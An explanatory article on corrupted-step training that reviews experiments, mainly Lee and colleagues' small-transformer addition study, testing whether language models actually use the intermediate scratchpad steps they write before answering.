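# Do trained models use their written intermediate steps? Experiments that corrupt the steps and keep the answers correct

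## Written steps and the ways they can help a model

Corrupted-step training tests whether a language model uses the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Researchers train a model on worked examples with random or wrong steps but correct final answers, then measure how well it answers new questions. Models that write out steps usually learn faster and answer more accurately than models that answer immediately, but this does not show that their answers depend on the steps. Training with written steps may make a model good enough to answer without using them.

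*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad, intermediate working that a model learns to write between the question and the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a very large model will write such working without further training if its prompt contains a few questions solved step by step.

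### Training on steps and answers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which in most arithmetic experiments are single digits and symbols. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one. Training goes through each example position by position and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token actually standing there becomes more probable. If an example consists of a question *q*, a trace *s* (the whole sequence of steps) and an answer *a*, then training raises

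log p(*s* | *q*) + log p(*a* | *q*, *s*),

where each term is itself a sum over tokens. The steps count towards this total just as the answer does, and a trace is often longer than its answer, so much of what the model learns may come from predicting steps.

At test time the model receives only the question, then writes its own trace, token by token, followed by the answer. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) stresses the difference between this and training. During training the model predicts each token from the example's preceding tokens, even where it would have written different ones. At test time it continues from its own output, including any mistakes, so small error rates add up. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has a more than 86% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens.

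In the second term of the formula, the answer can come from the question or the trace. The question is still in the model's context when it writes the answer, and the training objective doesn't require the model to take the answer from the trace if it can work the answer out from the question.

### Column addition and the order of the digits

Addition is a clear example because every step has one correct value. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) illustrate their training formats in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* with 128 + 367 = 495. Adding the columns from right to left goes as follows.

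| Column | Digits | Carry coming in | Total | Digit sum (A) | Carry passed on (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 and 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 and 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The "digit sum" is the digit one writes down, not the column's total. If column *i* holds the digits aᵢ and bᵢ and receives the carry cᵢ, its total is Tᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ. The digit sum is the remainder when Tᵢ is divided by 10, and the carry to the next column is 1 if Tᵢ is at least 10 and 0 otherwise.

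In Lee and colleagues' "simplified scratchpad", the model writes the digit sum (A) and the carry (C) for each column, starting with the units, and then writes the answer. The answer is the digit sums in reverse order, with a 1 in front if the last column carries, so a model could either copy it from the trace or add 128 and 367 again from scratch.

Without a scratchpad, the model has to write 495 from the left, starting with the digit that is hardest to work out. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the example 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds digits add to 3, and the tens digits add to 9, which produces no carry. But the units add to 12, and their carry turns the 9 into a 10, which makes the leading digit 4. If the second number were 252, the sum would be 399, so the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer. Working from right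 to left removes this difficulty, because each column needs only its own two digits and the carry from the previous column.

Lee and colleagues state both halves as lemmas and show the difference in practice. They trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. When the model wrote answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. When it wrote the digits in reverse (594 for 495), accuracy rose steeply between 1,000 and 4,000 examples and reached 100%. A scratchpad that starts from the units also lets the model work in this easier order, and it still ends with the answer written normally.

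A model may add accurately in the usual order without taking all the columns into account. Baeumel and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two mid-sized language models, behave as if they looked only one column ahead and guessed when that column's digits add to 9. They calculate that this shortcut would get the leading digit right 97.4% of the time. When the prompt held no solved example, Mistral got it right 94.6% of the time and Gemma 97.1%. The calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add to 9, so 95% is probably a fairer prediction. That is also close to the measured rates.

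Each digit of a sum depends on fewer things when the digits are written in reverse, but a network may not learn them in that order. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a similar small transformer on a million examples of sums of four numbers, and it converged faster with the digits in the usual order than in reverse. In both formats, the model learned the higher digits first, which is the opposite of the order used in column addition.

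Transformers can also do long calculations without writing out the steps. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to output products directly. On pairs of five-digit numbers, it scored about 1% in the ordinary format. When they padded the numbers to equal length with zeros and reversed the digits of the product, it scored 100%. The same changes gave near-perfect results on factors of up to 12 digits. A correct trace next to a correct answer therefore does not establish whether the calculation took place in the written steps or inside the model.

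### Three ways steps can help

**Reading the steps.** The answer may depend on the content of the trace. "Reading" here means only that the computation producing the answer takes the written step as an input. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word in each interval. The person has to write down anything they want to keep. The carry of 1 from the units column is the sort of result worth writing down. Levy and colleagues also warn that the person might write in a private code, which an onlooker who took the words at face value would misread.

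**Learning from the steps.** Training a model to predict steps changes its weights, and the changed model may be better at the task even when it no longer uses written steps. For example, a model trained to predict thousands of carries may have learned to compute them. The clearest evidence that training can help in this way comes from examples that put the steps after the answer. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had a larger model write explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions and trained three small models on them, with the explanation either before or after the answer. On one of the question sets, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on answers alone, 67.2% with explanations before the answer and 70.9% with explanations after it. A model trained with the explanation last gives its answer before generating any explanation,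 so the answer cannot depend on a written explanation. The same ranking held for all three models on all three question sets. These were commonsense questions, so the result does not settle how much of the gain in arithmetic comes from this effect.

In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a classifier with an extra output component that learns to reproduce a teacher model's explanations. They switch this component off at test time, so the classifier writes no reasoning.

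Wei and colleagues also tested prompts whose solved examples gave the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. That fits the explanation, because prompting, unlike training, doesn't change the weights, so the steps can't help by improving training.

Written steps can give a model **extra computation**. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits the work it can do before producing the next token. Every token written before the answer adds another round of processing, and later positions can use the results of earlier ones. Levy and colleagues note that each token adds the same amount of computation, regardless of its content. A trace might therefore help simply by being long. Researchers test this possibility with filler tokens, such as rows of dots.

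The three can operate together, and Nye and colleagues already listed two of them, stored intermediate results and additional computation, among the advantages of a scratchpad. But only reading makes the answer depend on the content of the steps at the moment of answering. To test for it, an experimenter can replace one digit in a trained model's trace with another and let the model finish. The weights and the number of tokens stay the same, so if the answer changes to match the new digit, the model was reading it.

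### Benefit and use

Written steps *benefit* a model if it is more accurate, or needs fewer examples, when it writes them than when it does not. Comparing models trained or run with and without steps can establish this. A model *uses* its steps if its final answer depends on what they say, so that changing a step changes the answer in a predictable way. Use is a property of a single model, and interfering with that model's steps provides evidence of it.

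Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define the two extremes exactly using a small task, arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers return to 0 after 96. The question 2 × 9 − 19 leads to the step 18 − 19 and then to the answer 96. If someone replaces the step with 30 − 19, a model using stepwise answering gives 11, because it computes the answer from the written step alone, while a model using skip-step answering still gives 96, because it computes the answer from the question alone. Real models can also fall between these extremes.

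Error-free training data and correct outputs cannot show which of the two rules the network has adopted, no matter how much of either there is. Both rules produce 96 and fit every example perfectly, and Wang and colleagues point out that any mixture of the two would as well.

The definition of use includes the word "predictable" because an edit may change the answer merely by disrupting the model. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) has models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, a task in which every intermediate arrangement has exactly one correct continuation. Xin plants a wrong arrangement and counts a run as following the edit only if the rest of the trace and the answer match what the remaining swaps would produce from that arrangement. Xin counts returns to the true sequence and other wrong answers as two separate categories.

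A model can benefit from training on written steps without using them to answer, and the reverse is also possible. In an invented example, models P and Q both write the simplified scratchpad and answer 98 of 100 test sums correctly. If trained on the same number of examples without steps, P's network would answer only 60 correctly and Q's would still answer 98, so only P benefits from the steps. If the tens digit in each model's trace for 128 + 367 is then changed from 9 to 2, P still answers 495, but Q answers 425. If the same happens across the test set, P is not using the steps. Practice on them may have taught it to add, but it now works out the answer from the question. Q does use the steps, copying even the wrong digits from them, although it could have done the sums without them.

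### Reading a sample-efficiency curve

Much of the evidence on whether written steps help a model comes from curves that plot accuracy on unseen problems against the number of training examples. Each point shows a separate model trained on that many examples, not one model at successive stages of training.

A format whose accuracy curve rises further to the left has better sample efficiency, meaning that models reach a given accuracy from fewer examples. In the addition experiments of Lee and colleagues, a detailed scratchpad that spelled out each operation reached 100% accuracy with 1,000 examples, the simplified scratchpad needed 2,000, and the reversed answer without steps needed more than twice that. The theoretical paper *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyzes mathematically how the number of examples a learner needs changes as the reasoning grows longer, both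 when it sees only final answers and when it also sees the steps.

Each curve levels off at the accuracy that more examples, within the range tested, no longer improve. With the usual digit order, accuracy levels off a little above 85%, so this format differs from the others in final accuracy as well as in learning speed. When two curves level off at the same height but rise at different speeds, as in the experiment with random digit sums and carries, the model needs more data with the worse format but eventually reaches the same accuracy.

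Counting examples also makes long formats look more efficient. A sum with a detailed scratchpad is many times longer than one without, and Lee and colleagues caution that the format that needs the fewest examples may not need the fewest tokens.

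## The addition experiment with random digit sums and carries

The best-known case of corrupted-step training is a small part of a long study by Lee and colleagues, who wanted to know what lets small transformers learn arithmetic from few examples. After finding that scratchpads help, they tested whether the digits in the scratchpad have to be right. They first reported the result in July 2023 and added the same experiment for subtraction in the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

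### The model and its training data

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a smaller version of GPT-2 with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters. They started from random weights, so the model had seen no numbers or language before the experiment. Each character was one token, so the model received 367 as three separate digits.

Drawing numbers of up to three digits uniformly produces a sum of two one-digit numbers about once in 10,000 draws, and produces sums with one or two carries more often than sums with none or three. Lee and colleagues corrected both imbalances. Their training set of 10,000 examples had all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, 900 sums with numbers of up to two digits and 9,000 with numbers of up to three. It had about 2,500 examples for each number of carries from zero to three. Smaller sets kept all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and had fewer of the rest.

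They tested each model on 10,000 sums that were not in its training set. They drew these sums uniformly, without balancing, so about four fifths of them add two three-digit numbers.

Two details of the training affect how to interpret the results. First, the model was trained to predict every character of an example, including the random digits of the question, so even the clean data contained many characters that no model could predict. Second, the scratchpad models went over their data many times. With the settings Lee and colleagues list, such a model processed about 819 million characters, or roughly 6,400 passes through a set of 2,000 short scratchpads.

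### Results with correct steps

They compared four ways of writing the same sum. The table uses their example, 128 + 367.

| Format | What the model writes after the question | Characters per example | Examples needed for 100% | Characters in that training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 13 | never reached | – |
| Reverse | 594 | 15 | more than 4,000 | more than 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | A and C for each column, then 495 | 64 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
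| Detailed scratchpad | the full working for each column, then 495 | 281 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

The detailed scratchpad first lists the digits of both numbers and counts them. For each column, it then gives the digits still to be added, the digit sums so far, the incoming carry and the calculation, such as 8+7+0=15. It puts each new digit sum at the front of the list, so the last line already contains 4, 9, 5 in the right order, which no line of the simplified scratchpad does.

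Models needed the fewest training examples with the detailed scratchpad, but the reverse format required the least text in the training set. Lee and colleagues also counted every character a model processed during training, including repeats. Models learned fastest from detailed scratchpads by this measure, so extra repetition does not explain the format's advantage.

The result for the plain format needs some qualification because the reverse format differed from it in more than digit order. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign at the beginning and end of every reversed example but not the plain ones. When they added the same signs to the plain format, accuracy at 10,000 examples rose from 88.17% to 97.76%. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length had almost the same effect. Results for the unmarked plain format also varied between runs, and another set of runs in the same paper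 averaged 92.65%.

Many of the plain model's errors were on sums with short numbers. It was right on 97.0% of sums of two three-digit numbers, but on only 27.8% of sums of a one-digit and a two-digit number, where the reverse model scored 96.4%. Part of the plain model's difficulty therefore seems to be identifying where numbers begin and end, but even with dollar signs, the plain format was less accurate than the reverse format and needed more examples.

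Lee and colleagues also trained three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on 1,000 sums in each format. The formats ranked in a similar order in these larger models, which had already learned from large amounts of text.

| GPT-3 version | Plain | Reverse | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (largest) | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
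| Ada (smallest) | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

With 1,000 simplified scratchpads, Ada did hardly better than with no steps, but with 1,000 detailed ones its addition was almost perfect. The amount of detail in each example affected the two smaller models much more than the largest.

### Random labels, correct answers

Lee and colleagues used the simplified scratchpad for the corruption experiment because the only things that vary in it are one digit sum and one carry per column. They made four kinds of training set: one with correct labels, one with random carries, one with random digit sums and one with both random. Their example is 686 + 886 = 1572.

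| Training set | Digit sums (units, tens, hundreds) | Carries (units, tens, hundreds) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2, 7, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1572 |
| Random carries | 2, 7, 5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1572 |
| Random digit sums | 0, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 1572 |
| Both random | 8, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1572 |

The question, answer, layout and length are the same in every row. At most six of the roughly 41 characters the model writes after the question differ between rows.

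A random label can be right by chance. In the second row the hundreds carry is correct, and in the last row only the tens carry is wrong. Lee and colleagues don't give the distribution of the random labels. If each carry were 0 or 1 with equal probability, half of the carries would be correct, and one example in eight would have all three right. If each digit sum were drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, one in ten would be correct, and one example in a thousand would have all three right. Under these assumptions, random carries corrupt the trace much less than random digit sums do. They also leave the last three digits of the answer in the trace.

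Lee and colleagues built the random labels into the dataset, so each question probably kept the same wrong steps throughout training. Even with 12,000 examples, a model would have seen each one about a thousand times, so it might have memorised some of the wrong digits. Memorising them would not help with the test questions, which were all new.

The experiment was meant to test whether the model learns to reason from the steps or uses the scratchpad merely "to improve its expressivity", the range of functions it can compute. If a scratchpad helps only by giving the model extra computation, random digits might help as much as correct ones. If the model needs correct steps to answer, random digits should cause a lasting drop in accuracy.

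The result fell between the two. Models trained with random labels needed more examples than those trained with correct labels, but they still reached full accuracy. Lee and colleagues plot the results without a table of values, and their discussion does not rank the three kinds of corruption. The addition curves run to about 12,000 examples, and models with the correct scratchpad need about 2,000, so random labels raised the requirement by a factor of six at most.

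Lee and colleagues conclude that the model can use the information in the steps, but can also gradually learn to add while ignoring them when they are noisy. The slower learning supports the first claim, and the eventual full accuracy supports the second. They did not alter the steps of the trained models to see whether the answers changed. Their only test with wrong tokens at answer time was a separate one, on models that write no steps.

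A model trained on random digit sums has no rule for predicting the next one, but at test time it has to write its own trace before it answers. On a new question, it will therefore write more or less arbitrary digits. If it still answers almost every question correctly, it must get the answer from somewhere other than those digits.

Models trained on random steps eventually reached full accuracy, while models trained without steps never did, even though both formats end with the answer in its usual order. Something about the scratchpad format may help even when its contents are wrong, as the expressivity explanation would predict. But the comparison isn't clean, because the scratchpad models received ten times as many weight updates and processed two and a half times as many characters as the plain models. Their examples also had line breaks and fixed words that show where each number ends,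 and clearer boundaries alone raised the plain format's accuracy to almost 98%.

For subtraction, too, the model learned more slowly but then reached full accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because the simplified scratchpad for subtraction contains an extra line that puts the result together. For 396 − 262, the line 100+34=134 comes after the column labels and before the answer, 134. Lee and colleagues write that they replaced the digit sums and carries, but they print corrupted examples only for addition. If the extra line stayed correct, the model could have copied the answer from it without subtracting anything itself.

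### How the design differs from random labels in prompts

The idea for the experiment came from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), in which Min and colleagues gave language models a few solved examples before each question and replaced the examples' correct labels with random ones. The models did almost as well as with correct labels. Lee and colleagues call their own experiment "inherently different", so this result may not mean that random digit sums and carries would also do little harm.

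Min and colleagues corrupted the final labels of the examples, which correspond to the sum in an addition problem, whereas Lee and colleagues kept every final answer correct and corrupted only the steps before it. Min and colleagues also put their random labels in the prompt, which does not change a model's weights. Their models had already learned from correct labels in training and could apply what they had learned to a wide range of tasks. Lee and colleagues corrupted the training data, so NanoGPT could learn addition only from the corrupted examples, and it was trained and tested on that one task.

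The effect can therefore be small in the first setting and larger in the second. A model that can already classify film reviews may need a prompt's examples only to see what kind of answer to give, and wrong labels show that about as well as right ones. A model that can't yet add has to learn from its examples how the digits of the question determine the answer. When the steps are random, it has to solve that problem all at once instead of in the parts that correct steps provide.

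### Replacing all the steps with symbols

Randomizing the digit sums and carries leaves most of the scratchpad intact. In a companion test, Lee and colleagues replaced all the intermediate steps of the detailed scratchpad, either with repeated "#" characters or with random characters from the model's vocabulary. A model writes about 258 characters after the question in the detailed format, compared with five in the plain one, and they wanted to know whether the extra length explained its success.

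Training with the intact scratchpad took fewer examples than training with either replacement. Lee and colleagues infer that the scratchpad's advantage comes from dividing addition into simpler functions rather than from its length. The noise that unpredictable random characters add to training can't fully explain the difference, because a row of identical symbols, which is trivial to predict, also required more examples.

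The test shows that 258 characters of arbitrary text cannot substitute for 258 characters of correct working. It does not show that length is irrelevant, because its plot has curves for the intact scratchpad and the two replacements but none for a model that writes no steps. A row of "#" might still be better than no steps.

### When correct steps fail to help

If scratchpads work by dividing a task into simpler parts, correct steps should help less when one of the parts is difficult. Lee and colleagues tested this with two detailed scratchpads for subtraction. The first works through the columns from the right, borrowing where necessary, and corrects the result at the end if it is negative. The second, which resembles what people do on paper, starts by comparing the two numbers. If the number being subtracted is larger, it swaps them and puts a minus sign in front of the result.

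With 10,000 training examples, the first version reached 100% and the second 89.9%. Without steps, the reversed answer format scored 99.6% and the plain format 80.5%. A correct scratchpad can thus do worse than the better of the two formats without steps. In most of the second version's errors, the model misjudged which number was larger at the start and then carried out the remaining steps correctly.

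These errors are weak evidence that the written comparison influenced the answer, since wrong comparisons occurred with wrong results. But a model that cannot identify the larger of two numbers would probably get the sign wrong whether or not it used the written comparison.

The sine function is a more extreme case. Its scratchpad lists approximations from a Taylor series, a sum in which each new term contains a higher power of the input. To get from one line to the next, the model has to cube a four-decimal number or raise it to the fifth power, which Lee and colleagues say may be no easier than computing the sine directly. After training on 1,000 examples, the share of answers within 0.005 of the correct value was lower with steps than without them, falling from 85.5% to 72.8% for the largest GPT-3 model and from 80.8% to 15% for Curie.

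Written steps gave mixed results for square roots, where they follow Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeated division. With the same tolerance, Davinci did about equally well with and without the steps, Curie did worse with them, and Ada improved from 32.2% to 45.8%. All these traces were correct apart from rounding to four decimals, so correctness alone doesn't make a trace useful to learn from. The large benefit in addition depends on each column being an easy problem.

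### Other formats and longer numbers

Training on written steps might teach a model to add in a way that it could later use without writing the steps. Lee and colleagues have some evidence on this from models that learned three-digit addition in one format and were then trained on four-digit addition in another. Models learned fastest when the format stayed the same. For four-digit sums in the plain format, earlier training on plain sums prepared models better than earlier training on scratchpads, and models used to the detailed scratchpad had particular difficulty with the other formats.

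If correct steps had taught the network a general ability to add, one would expect that ability to help when the steps were removed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model first had to unlearn the wordy format. A detailed scratchpad is full of letters and brackets, and a model trained on thousands of examples will tend to produce them even when the answer should contain only digits. That tendency could hide an ability to add, so the slow start doesn't prove that the ability was missing, but it does give some reason to doubt that scratchpad training transfers easily to answering without steps.

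Training on longer numbers worked better within a single format. Lee and colleagues repeated the clean comparison with numbers of up to five, seven and ten digits. As the numbers got longer, the plain format needed more examples, while the reverse and scratchpad formats needed a fairly steady number. In these formats, a model that could already add numbers of a given length needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to learn one more digit. When they trained three-digit models on four-digit sums alone, the plain model could no longer add shorter numbers, but the detailed-scratchpad model still could.

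Without such further training, none of the models could handle numbers longer than those they had seen. In one failure, the wrong answer was consistent with an error in the trace. Lee and colleagues asked a model trained on detailed scratchpads for numbers of up to three digits to add 8465 and 3541, which make 12,006. At the start of its trace, the model wrote the numbers as 846 and 351, dropping a digit from each. It then added these shorter numbers correctly and answered 1197.

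When Lee and colleagues supplied the two numbers written out correctly as lists of four digits, the model dropped the last digit of each on the next line and answered 1200, the sum of 846 and 354. In both cases the answer matched the trace but not the question. In another case, they supplied all but one of the intermediate steps, and the model lost a digit when it compiled the final list. That list and the carry together read 1206, but the model answered 1006, which matches neither the trace nor the question. Lee and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the failure on longer numbers and did not count how often each kind occurred. All the cases also come from a model trained on correct steps, so its training rewarded copying the answer from the trace.

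## What the learning curves can and cannot separate

Lee and colleagues conclude from their learning curves for addition that a model can use its written steps and can also learn to ignore them. How well the curves support these conclusions depends on how much of the sum each kind of corrupted trace still contains. Lee and colleagues do not calculate this, but it can be worked out from their format and the rules of column addition.

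### What each trace leaves usable

For 686 + 886 = 1572, the correct digit sums are 2, 7 and 5, starting from the units, and all three carries are 1.

| Labels in the trace | Answer digits the model can copy | Answer digits it has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 5, 7, 2 | none |
| Random carries | 5, 7, 2 | 1 |
| Random digit sums | 1 | 5, 7, 2 |
| Both random | none | 1, 5, 7, 2 |

Even with random carries, the model can easily work out the leading 1. A column carries exactly when its digit sum is smaller than its two question digits added together. In the hundreds column, 5 is smaller than 6 + 8, so the column carries. The rule works because a carry takes 10 off the column's total, while the carry coming in adds at most 1. Without a carry, the digit sum is the whole total, which can't be smaller than the two digits together. The model can recover the other carries in the same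 way while it writes the trace. Random carries therefore make the sum a little harder but don't remove any information the model needs.

When the digit sums are random but the carries are correct, the model still has to do some addition, but it no longer has to work out the carries. It can copy the leading 1 of the answer from the last carry. Each of the other digits requires adding one column: 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 gives the 5, 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 gives the 7, and 6 + 6 = 12 gives the 2. There are only 200 such column problems, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry.

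When both kinds of label are random, the model has to work out the carries and every answer digit from 686 and 886, and it has to write the leading digit first. Only this condition tests whether NanoGPT can do the whole sum without help from the written labels. A model that reaches full accuracy when only the carries are random may still be using its trace, which contains three of the four answer digits.

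### The loss that no model can remove

Random labels also give the model something it cannot learn. For each character, the training loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the character that is actually there. Suppose a label is equally likely to take any of *k* values, whatever comes before it. The best prediction gives each value a probability of 1/*k*, which makes the average loss ln *k*. Any other prediction does worse on average. If the labels are uniform, a random digit sum therefore costs at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and a random carry costs at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For three columns, the minimum is

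3 × (ln 10 + ln 2) ≈ 8.99 nats.

Random carries account for 2.08 nats of this and random digit sums for 6.91. The training loss could fall below the minimum only if the model memorised labels.

The question's digits also have an unavoidable loss, about 13.6 nats for two three-digit numbers drawn uniformly. Randomizing all the labels raises the total to about 22.6 nats and doubles the number of unpredictable characters from six to twelve.

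The extra loss does not limit accuracy, because a model can spread its probability evenly over the random labels and still be certain of the right answer. The loss may slow training, though. Each character changes the weights by an amount that depends on how far the prediction was from what came next. This difference is close to zero for an answer digit the model has learned, but it never disappears for a random digit sum, because even the best prediction puts 90% of the probability on wrong digits.

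These changes mostly cancel over many examples, but they add noise to each update. With Lee and colleagues' settings, one update covers about 256 scratchpads containing about 1,500 random labels and at most 1,024 answer digits.

### Why the curve rises later

Models trained with random digit sums in their intermediate steps need more examples than models trained with correct ones. One possible reason is that the model uses the sums it writes. If it can write correct sums, it can produce the answer mostly by copying their digits, which is an easy rule to learn. Copying doesn't give the right answer when the sums are random.

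Correct labels might also help by teaching sub-skills. A training set of 2,000 scratchpads contains about 5,600 digit sums and as many carries, and each one gives the model practice in adding a column. Random labels also remove this practice, so the learning curve should rise more slowly under either explanation.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that one digit can help a model learn others even if the model cannot read that digit when it writes them. The model was trained to add four numbers and write the answer in reverse, but the thousands digit in the training data was replaced with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model then failed to learn the other three digits, although their labels were all correct. Its error rate on them stayed near 90%, the same as guessing. The model writes those three digits first, so it could not have read the thousands digit while writing them. Correct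 thousands digits must have helped by changing the weights.

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also separated the effect of lacking correct labels from the effect of noise in random ones. They restored the correct thousands digit but left it out of the loss, so the model got neither noise nor a training signal from it. The other digits still had error rates near 90% after 800,000 updates. Losing the training signal was therefore enough to stop the model from learning, even without noise.

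Random labels had a milder effect in the usual digit order. When Zhao and colleagues randomized the hundreds digit, the model still learned the tens and units, but it needed about five times as many updates, 125,000 instead of about 25,000 for the tens and 200,000 instead of 40,000 for the units. This resembles the pattern in Lee and colleagues' curves, though Zhao and colleagues corrupted digits of the answer itself and measured training time, not the number of different examples.

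These results make the sub-skill explanation credible for addition, but do not show how much of the delay in Lee and colleagues' experiment it accounts for. One could test this by putting the correct column labels after the answer, as Wadhwa and colleagues put explanations after the answers to commonsense questions. The comparison would need a second model that also writes the answer first but writes no labels, because writing the answer first also removes any help the trace gives with the order of the digits.

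### Full accuracy in a different model

The model trained with both kinds of random label eventually adds almost perfectly, so correct steps are not necessary for learning three-digit addition in this format. This model must compute its answers from the question, because the labels it writes are arbitrary.

These results don't show that a model trained on correct steps ignores them, because that is a different model whose training favoured a different rule. In the clean training set, copying the digit sums in reverse always gives the last three digits of the answer, so training rewards copying. When the digit sums are random, copying them almost never gives the correct digits, so the network learns not to copy.

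Lee and colleagues have some evidence, from models that write only the answer, that models trained on correct digits depend on them. They replaced the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and had the model write the next digit. The model trained on reversed answers got that digit exactly right 81.26% of the time and was never off by more than 1. Its accuracy is close to 100% without the replacement, so the wrong digits changed some of its answers.

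We would expect errors of 1 if the model added the column from the question but took the carry partly from the digits already written. The plain model was disrupted more easily, getting the next digit right only 49.88% of the time. When Lee and colleagues instead changed only the second digit, and only by 1, the plain model scored 99.85% and the reverse model 90.47%. How much a model seems to use earlier digits therefore depends on the order of the digits and the kind of corruption.

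Apart from a possible leading 1, the digits of a reversed answer match the scratchpad's digit sums, in the same order, although they are not scratchpad labels. It would be surprising if a network that uses these digits in one format made no use of them in the other.

### Other differences between the runs

The four label conditions differ only in their labels, so comparisons among them are fair. Comparisons with the plain format are weaker, because it had no markers, fewer updates, and more characters per update (65,536, compared with 16,384 for the scratchpad models). With markers and longer training, the plain format might also have reached 100%, so its lower accuracy is poor evidence that random steps are better than none.

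The comparison between random labels and the reverse format depends on whether one counts examples or characters. A set of 12,000 scratchpads, about the largest in the plotted range, contains 768,000 characters. If a model with random labels needed the whole set, it would need up to 12 times as much text as a reverse-format model, which writes no steps and only reverses its answer.

The task may also be too easy to show whether steps are needed. NanoGPT can learn three-digit addition from reversed answers alone, even without seeing every number in training. Lee and colleagues removed 500 randomly chosen numbers from the training data, about half of the numbers with up to three digits. A model trained on reversed answers still got 99.99% of a random set of sums right, and 100% of the sums that involved the missing numbers.

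They also compare learning to add with filling in a table. If one knows 12 + 30, 12 + 31 and 15 + 30, one can infer 15 + 31 without handling any carries. For two-digit addition, NanoGPT became almost perfect after seeing about 1,500 of the 10,000 possible sums, and so did a simple algorithm for completing such tables. Unlike NanoGPT, which can add numbers it has never seen, the algorithm cannot fill in a row with no known entries. But both show that a modest number of correct answers can be enough to learn addition without any steps.

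A model that can learn a task from answers alone can ignore bad steps. Lee and colleagues tested random labels only on numbers of up to three digits. Random labels might have a very different effect on ten-digit addition, where the plain format needs many more examples, or on a task the network cannot do without intermediate steps.

### The missing controls

A fair baseline without steps would keep the scratchpad format's markers and line breaks and use the same number and size of updates. If this baseline also reached full accuracy, the random labels would have contributed nothing to the final result. Otherwise, something about the longer format would have to explain the difference.

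Another control would replace every label with the same symbol, such as "A->#, C->#". This keeps the length and layout of the simplified scratchpad and adds no unavoidable loss. If a model learned faster with these symbols than with random labels, that would be evidence that noise accounts for part of the delay. Lee and colleagues replaced steps with a repeated symbol, but only in the detailed scratchpad. A further check on the noise would be to leave random labels in the text but exclude them from the loss, as Zhao and colleagues did with one digit.

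Neither control would show whether a model trained on correct steps uses them. Testing that requires changing the steps the trained model writes. One could change a digit sum and see whether the answer changes, or change a carry and see whether the next digit sum changes. If the units carry for 686 + 886 is changed from 1 to 0, a model that uses it will write 6 instead of 7 for the tens digit. Researchers have since made similar edits in other tasks.

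The edit has to give different answers under the two rules, and it isn't always easy to tell whether it does. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model trained on numbers of up to three digits received the complete and correct working for 8465 + 3541 = 12,006 and only had to write the answer. It wrote 1206. It might have dropped a zero while copying from the trace, or it might have ignored the trace and added the numbers in the question without their hundreds digits, since 865 + 341 is also 1206.

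### The order in which models learn the digits

If scratchpads help because they divide addition into columns, one might expect a model to learn the columns in the order of the written method, starting with the units. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two kinds of scratchpad for sums of four numbers. For 811 + 856 + 239 + 313, the shorter one groups the digits by place,

100(8+8+2+3) + 10(1+5+3+1) + 1(1+6+9+3),

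and goes straight to 2219. The longer one adds each group first, which gives 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19), and then writes 2219.

Both scratchpads made training much faster. The model needed about 60,000 updates without a scratchpad, 10,000 with the shorter one and 1,000 with the longer one. In all three cases, it learned the thousands digit first. It then learned the other digits from highest to lowest without a scratchpad or with the shorter one, but almost at the same time with the longer one. The highest-first order also appeared without scratchpads in versions with 20 million and 100 million parameters, and in a billion-parameter language model that had already been trained on ordinary text.

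Zhao and colleagues attribute the order in which a network learns the digits to the simple correlations it can pick up. If one tens digit in a sum of two numbers is 2 and the other could be anything, the tens digit of the answer is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, so the 2 alone doesn't help predict it. Also knowing that the column carries narrows the answer's digit to 0, 1 or 2. The leading digit is easier to predict because large numbers tend to have large sums. On this account, the network learns the leading digit first, and the carry information it gains makes the next digit easier to learn.

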